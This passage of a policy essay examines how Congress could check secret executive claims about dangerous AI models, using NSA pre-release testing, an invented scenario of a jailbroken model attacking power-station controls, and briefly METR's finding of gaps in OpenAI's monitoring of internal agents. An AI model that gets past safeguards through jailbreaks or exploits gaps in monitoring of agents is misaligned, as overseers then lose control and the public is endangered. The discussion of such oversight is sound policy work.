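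It is unclear how much testing the NSA does under this programme. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models" but did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

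The NSA also uses these models. According to press accounts cited by Defense One, the agency has been trying out Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that wants a model for its own operations has an interest in who else may use it, so it is not a neutral judge of how dangerous the model is.

The Commerce Department's testing centre could provide a second opinion. It had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. But the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), written by a senator in June, cites reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November, says officials at the centre had recently been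 asked to report informally to a White House office. In an emergency, the executive branch would therefore supply the claim about the threat, the tests behind it and the briefing.

### Senator Schumer's request

On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted officials to explain how they test advanced models, how they keep critical technology from China, and how they would defend hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-enabled attacks. His statement gave no date for the briefing and named no officials who would attend, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). There is no public sign that the briefing had taken place by early December.

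Schumer belonged to the Gang of Eight, so one of the best-informed members of Congress was asking in public how the testing worked. Mark Warner, another of the eight, had signed a letter in August with four other Democratic senators about the order against Anthropic. That letter, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), describes the reason for the order as "an undisclosed national security concern later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". Both men may have known more than they could say. But CyberScoop reported that the senators also insisted in the letter that the executive branch keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers Congress has delegated, which suggests that they did not think the executive branch had done so.

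Even if Schumer gets his briefing, it will probably be too general to help him test a particular claim. At the first classified briefing on AI for all senators, in July 2023, Schumer found what he learned "eye-opening". Senator Eric Schmitt told Fox News that the best thing senators could do for now was to "get a firm understanding".

### What an adviser would need

Getting a clearance can take months, so the adviser would need one before the emergency. The adviser would also need access to the compartments containing the NSA's benchmark and the intelligence on likely attackers. Officials can create a new compartment for a new operation, so Congress and the president would have to agree beforehand that the Gang of Eight's adviser gets access whenever officials brief the group.

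The adviser would then need the raw test records, including the exact prompts, every attempt (failed or successful), the version of the model, the tools it could use, and whatever the testers did by hand. A summary would not be enough, because whoever wrote it would already have decided which results matter.

Records only cover what the agency chose to test, so the adviser should also be able to run the model. If the NSA has its own copy, the adviser can repeat the tests on it. If the NSA uses a service that the company controls, the company may see the classified test tasks, and an order shutting down the model could also stop the adviser's tests. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 this way in June. A secret order should therefore leave at least one copy running for testers.

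The developer's engineers may know of an innocent explanation for a result, or of a worse result that the government missed. But a secret order might forbid the company from discussing the matter with anyone, so the order would have to include an explicit exception for the adviser.

Finally, government staff who disagree with the official claim need a quick way to tell the adviser. The existing route is too slow for an emergency. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can report a false statement to Congress through the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven more days to pass it on. The adviser should be able to telephone the people who ran the tests, without their managers on the line, and ask whether anyone disputed the conclusion.

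One person is unlikely to know enough about AI models, industrial equipment and foreign intelligence. Two or three advisers with different backgrounds, at least one always on call, would be more realistic.

### A secret order, hour by hour

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday the president secretly orders an American company to shut down an unreleased model. Officials tell the Gang of Eight that the model can break into power stations' control systems, that no other model can, and that a simple jailbreak defeats its safeguards. They also say that a foreign intelligence service has stolen a copy and will attack within a week. The case and its numbers are invented, and the adviser has all the access described above.

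By 8 p.m. the adviser has read the test record. The model broke into a replica control system in three of 60 attempts, each time with access to the system's source code. The claim that it "can break in" is true, but an attacker without the source code might find it much harder. The adviser has also tried the jailbreak, which takes minutes, and asked the testers and the company whether they agree with the official account.

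The claim that no other model can do this takes longer to check. Suppose the agency also tested the best public model, which failed all 60 times. There were three successes in 120 attempts, and the new model had all of them. If the two models were equally good, the chance of this would be

(60 × 59 × 58) ÷ (120 × 119 × 118) ≈ 12 per cent

so the result is only weak evidence that the new model is better.

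If each attempt takes four hours and the testers can run 60 copies of each model at once, they can make 240 attempts with each in 16 hours. Suppose the new model now succeeds 12 times and the public model never does. Luck would give all 12 successes to the new model less than once in 4,000 times, so by Saturday evening the adviser can say with some confidence that it is better. If the public model succeeds even once, the claim that no other model can do it is false. (The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is more reasonable if they cover many different systems.)

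The theft is harder to establish. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take at least 2.2 hours. Within a day, engineers can search the company's network records for a transfer of that size. But that search could miss a thief who copied the model in small pieces over several months or carried it out on a disk.

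| Claim | After 2 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can break into power-station controls | The adviser knows what it did in the agency's tests | Testers have repeated the tests on new targets | Engineers have tried its exploits on real equipment |
| No other model can | Unknown, unless the agency made a good comparison | Testers have compared it with one public model | They have compared it with several |
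| A jailbreak defeats the safeguards | The adviser has tried it | Testers know which dangerous tasks it unlocks | The company may have a repair to test |
| A foreign service has a copy | The adviser has read the intelligence and any dissents | Engineers have looked for large transfers | A fuller search is under way, but cannot rule out theft |
| An attack will come within a week | The adviser knows who disagrees and why | Little has changed | Some early signs may have appeared, or failed to appear |

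By Monday evening the members would know a good deal about the model, but they still would not know whether anyone was about to use it. On Friday, a member could reasonably support the order for three days only and make further support depend on the weekend's tests.

### Deeks's two black boxes

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that when national security agencies use AI, it becomes harder for Congress, the courts and the government's own lawyers to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently. She describes both the AI system and the agency as black boxes, because even the system's developers often cannot explain why it produced a particular result, and the agency keeps its work secret. In a 2023 article, she suggested regulating high-risk uses of AI in national security somewhat like covert action, with presidential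 approval and notice to Congress.

Deeks is mainly concerned with the government's own use of AI, such as for choosing military targets. The inner box is less of an obstacle when officials make a claim about a company's model. A tester can see that a model found a flaw without knowing why it did. Understanding the model's inner workings would be more useful for predicting what it might do unsupervised. For the first three claims about the imaginary model, the main difficulty is getting access, which Congress could arrange in advance. With more notice of the kind Deeks proposes, members would learn about more of these decisions, but they would still need someone to do the testing.

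### Proposals for more testers

Most current proposals would put the new testers outside Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in December. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

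Evaluators who already worked inside a company could answer many of an adviser's questions within the first two hours. But under the SAFE AI Act they would work for the executive branch, and most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Congress could amend any of the bills to give its own cleared advisers the right to see the evaluators' records.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the existing framework because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. They would be a useful check on the companies, but a weaker one on the NSA, because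 they work under contract to the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds also urged the administration to require outside testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). In 2019, Rounds had been content with briefings on the Pentagon's cyber rules.

Congress could also hire the engineers itself. Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment would give Congress a permanent staff, though the old office was much better at long studies than at emergencies. The TechCongress fellowship programme places technologists in congressional offices, but a temporary fellow might spend much of the appointment waiting for a clearance. The quickest option is probably for the two intelligence committees to appoint a few advisers and negotiate access for them now.

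### Leaks, clearances and conflicts of interest

Every adviser is one more person who could leak. The NSA cleared 3,033 people for its warrantless surveillance programme, so three advisers would have increased that number by 0.1 per cent. If only 100 people knew about an order against an AI model, three more would be an increase of 3 per cent, and thieves could learn from a leak which model was worth stealing. Keeping the records in a secure room and logging who reads them would reduce the risk. Choosing the advisers beforehand would also help, because members would not have to look for an expert during the emergency.

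A president could refuse advisers access. The usual authority for this is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Court ruled that a federal employment board could not review the Navy's judgement. It said the president's power to control access to secrets comes primarily from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

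But *Egan* was about one worker's clearance, and the Court was interpreting a statute. It did not decide whether Congress may require access for its own advisers. The opinion says courts are reluctant to interfere in military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which leaves some room for such a law. Congress already requires agencies to give the intelligence committees material on covert action. A president who thought the new law unconstitutional could still refuse, though, and no court is likely to settle the matter in 72 hours. In an emergency, an agreement the president has accepted in advance, backed by Congress's control of the budget, would be more useful than a good legal argument.

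The experts' ties to AI companies are a harder problem. Many of the people who best understand advanced models have worked for a leading developer, and some own shares in one. A former Anthropic employee might go easy on the company or hope to return, while an adviser from a rival might welcome an order against it. Congress could require advisers to sell their shares and stay out of cases involving recent employers, but strict rules would exclude some of the best candidates. Having a second adviser repeat the important tests seems a better safeguard than searching for someone with no ties.

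The remaining problem is delay, which matters most if the threat is real. The government can shut down the model on Friday and let the adviser check the claim over the weekend, because the company can switch the model back on. This doesn't work for an irreversible action, such as destroying a foreign data centre. In that case, members would have to decide how much harm they expected from waiting even two hours.

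A mistaken order also does more harm the longer it lasts. The June restrictions on Anthropic took 18 days to lift in full, six times as long as the hypothetical weekend of tests. According to the senators' August letter, the share price of a Chinese AI company on a US trade blacklist nearly doubled while the restrictions were in force.

### Companies and foreign institutes as rival sources

Members who doubted the NSA's description of its phone-records system had almost nobody outside the government to ask. The telephone companies knew which records they had given the agency but not how it searched them. An AI developer, by contrast, has its own test results and records of how people use its model, and its competitors have models for comparison. Foreign bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run tests. Anthropic could publicly dispute the government's case on the day of the June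 order.

Companies also brief Congress directly. In April OpenAI held several briefings for House and Senate committees in one week, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), and Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to tell lawmakers about its next models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). These companies want customers to think their models are powerful and officials to think they are safe, so members should not simply believe them over the NSA. But an adviser with both accounts can look for where they conflict and test those points first.

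According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government, in private talks that began in the summer, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December the NSA said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The reported request and the NSA's statement could both be true, since a pause in one line of research need not slow AI as a whole.

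If officials had told the Gang of Eight about this in August, an adviser could have tested part of the claim. Short encryption keys are much easier to break than the ones in normal use, so the adviser could have run a company's method on short keys, measured how quickly the work grows as the keys get longer, and estimated the computing power needed to break one of normal length. The adviser could also have asked whether the companies had made the same discovery separately, because two independent discoveries are much better evidence than one company's warning. OpenAI and Anthropic later said that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though these posed no immediate threat.

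But a company that needs officials' goodwill may not remain a rival source for long. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI made significant changes to it at the government's request, without any public order like the one Anthropic received. A developer in that position may prefer to settle a disagreement quietly rather than tell Congress that the NSA is wrong.

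Company records can also be incomplete. In October, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. Two outside researchers had tested the system for three weeks.

Independent evidence is easiest to get for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. The White House has excluded them from its voluntary testing programme, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The programme gives the government early access to models that outsiders cannot yet use. Competitors cannot compare such a model with their own, and a foreign institute can test it only if the developer allows it and the US government does not object. Unless Congress's adviser can run the model too, members will have to rely on the developer and the NSA.
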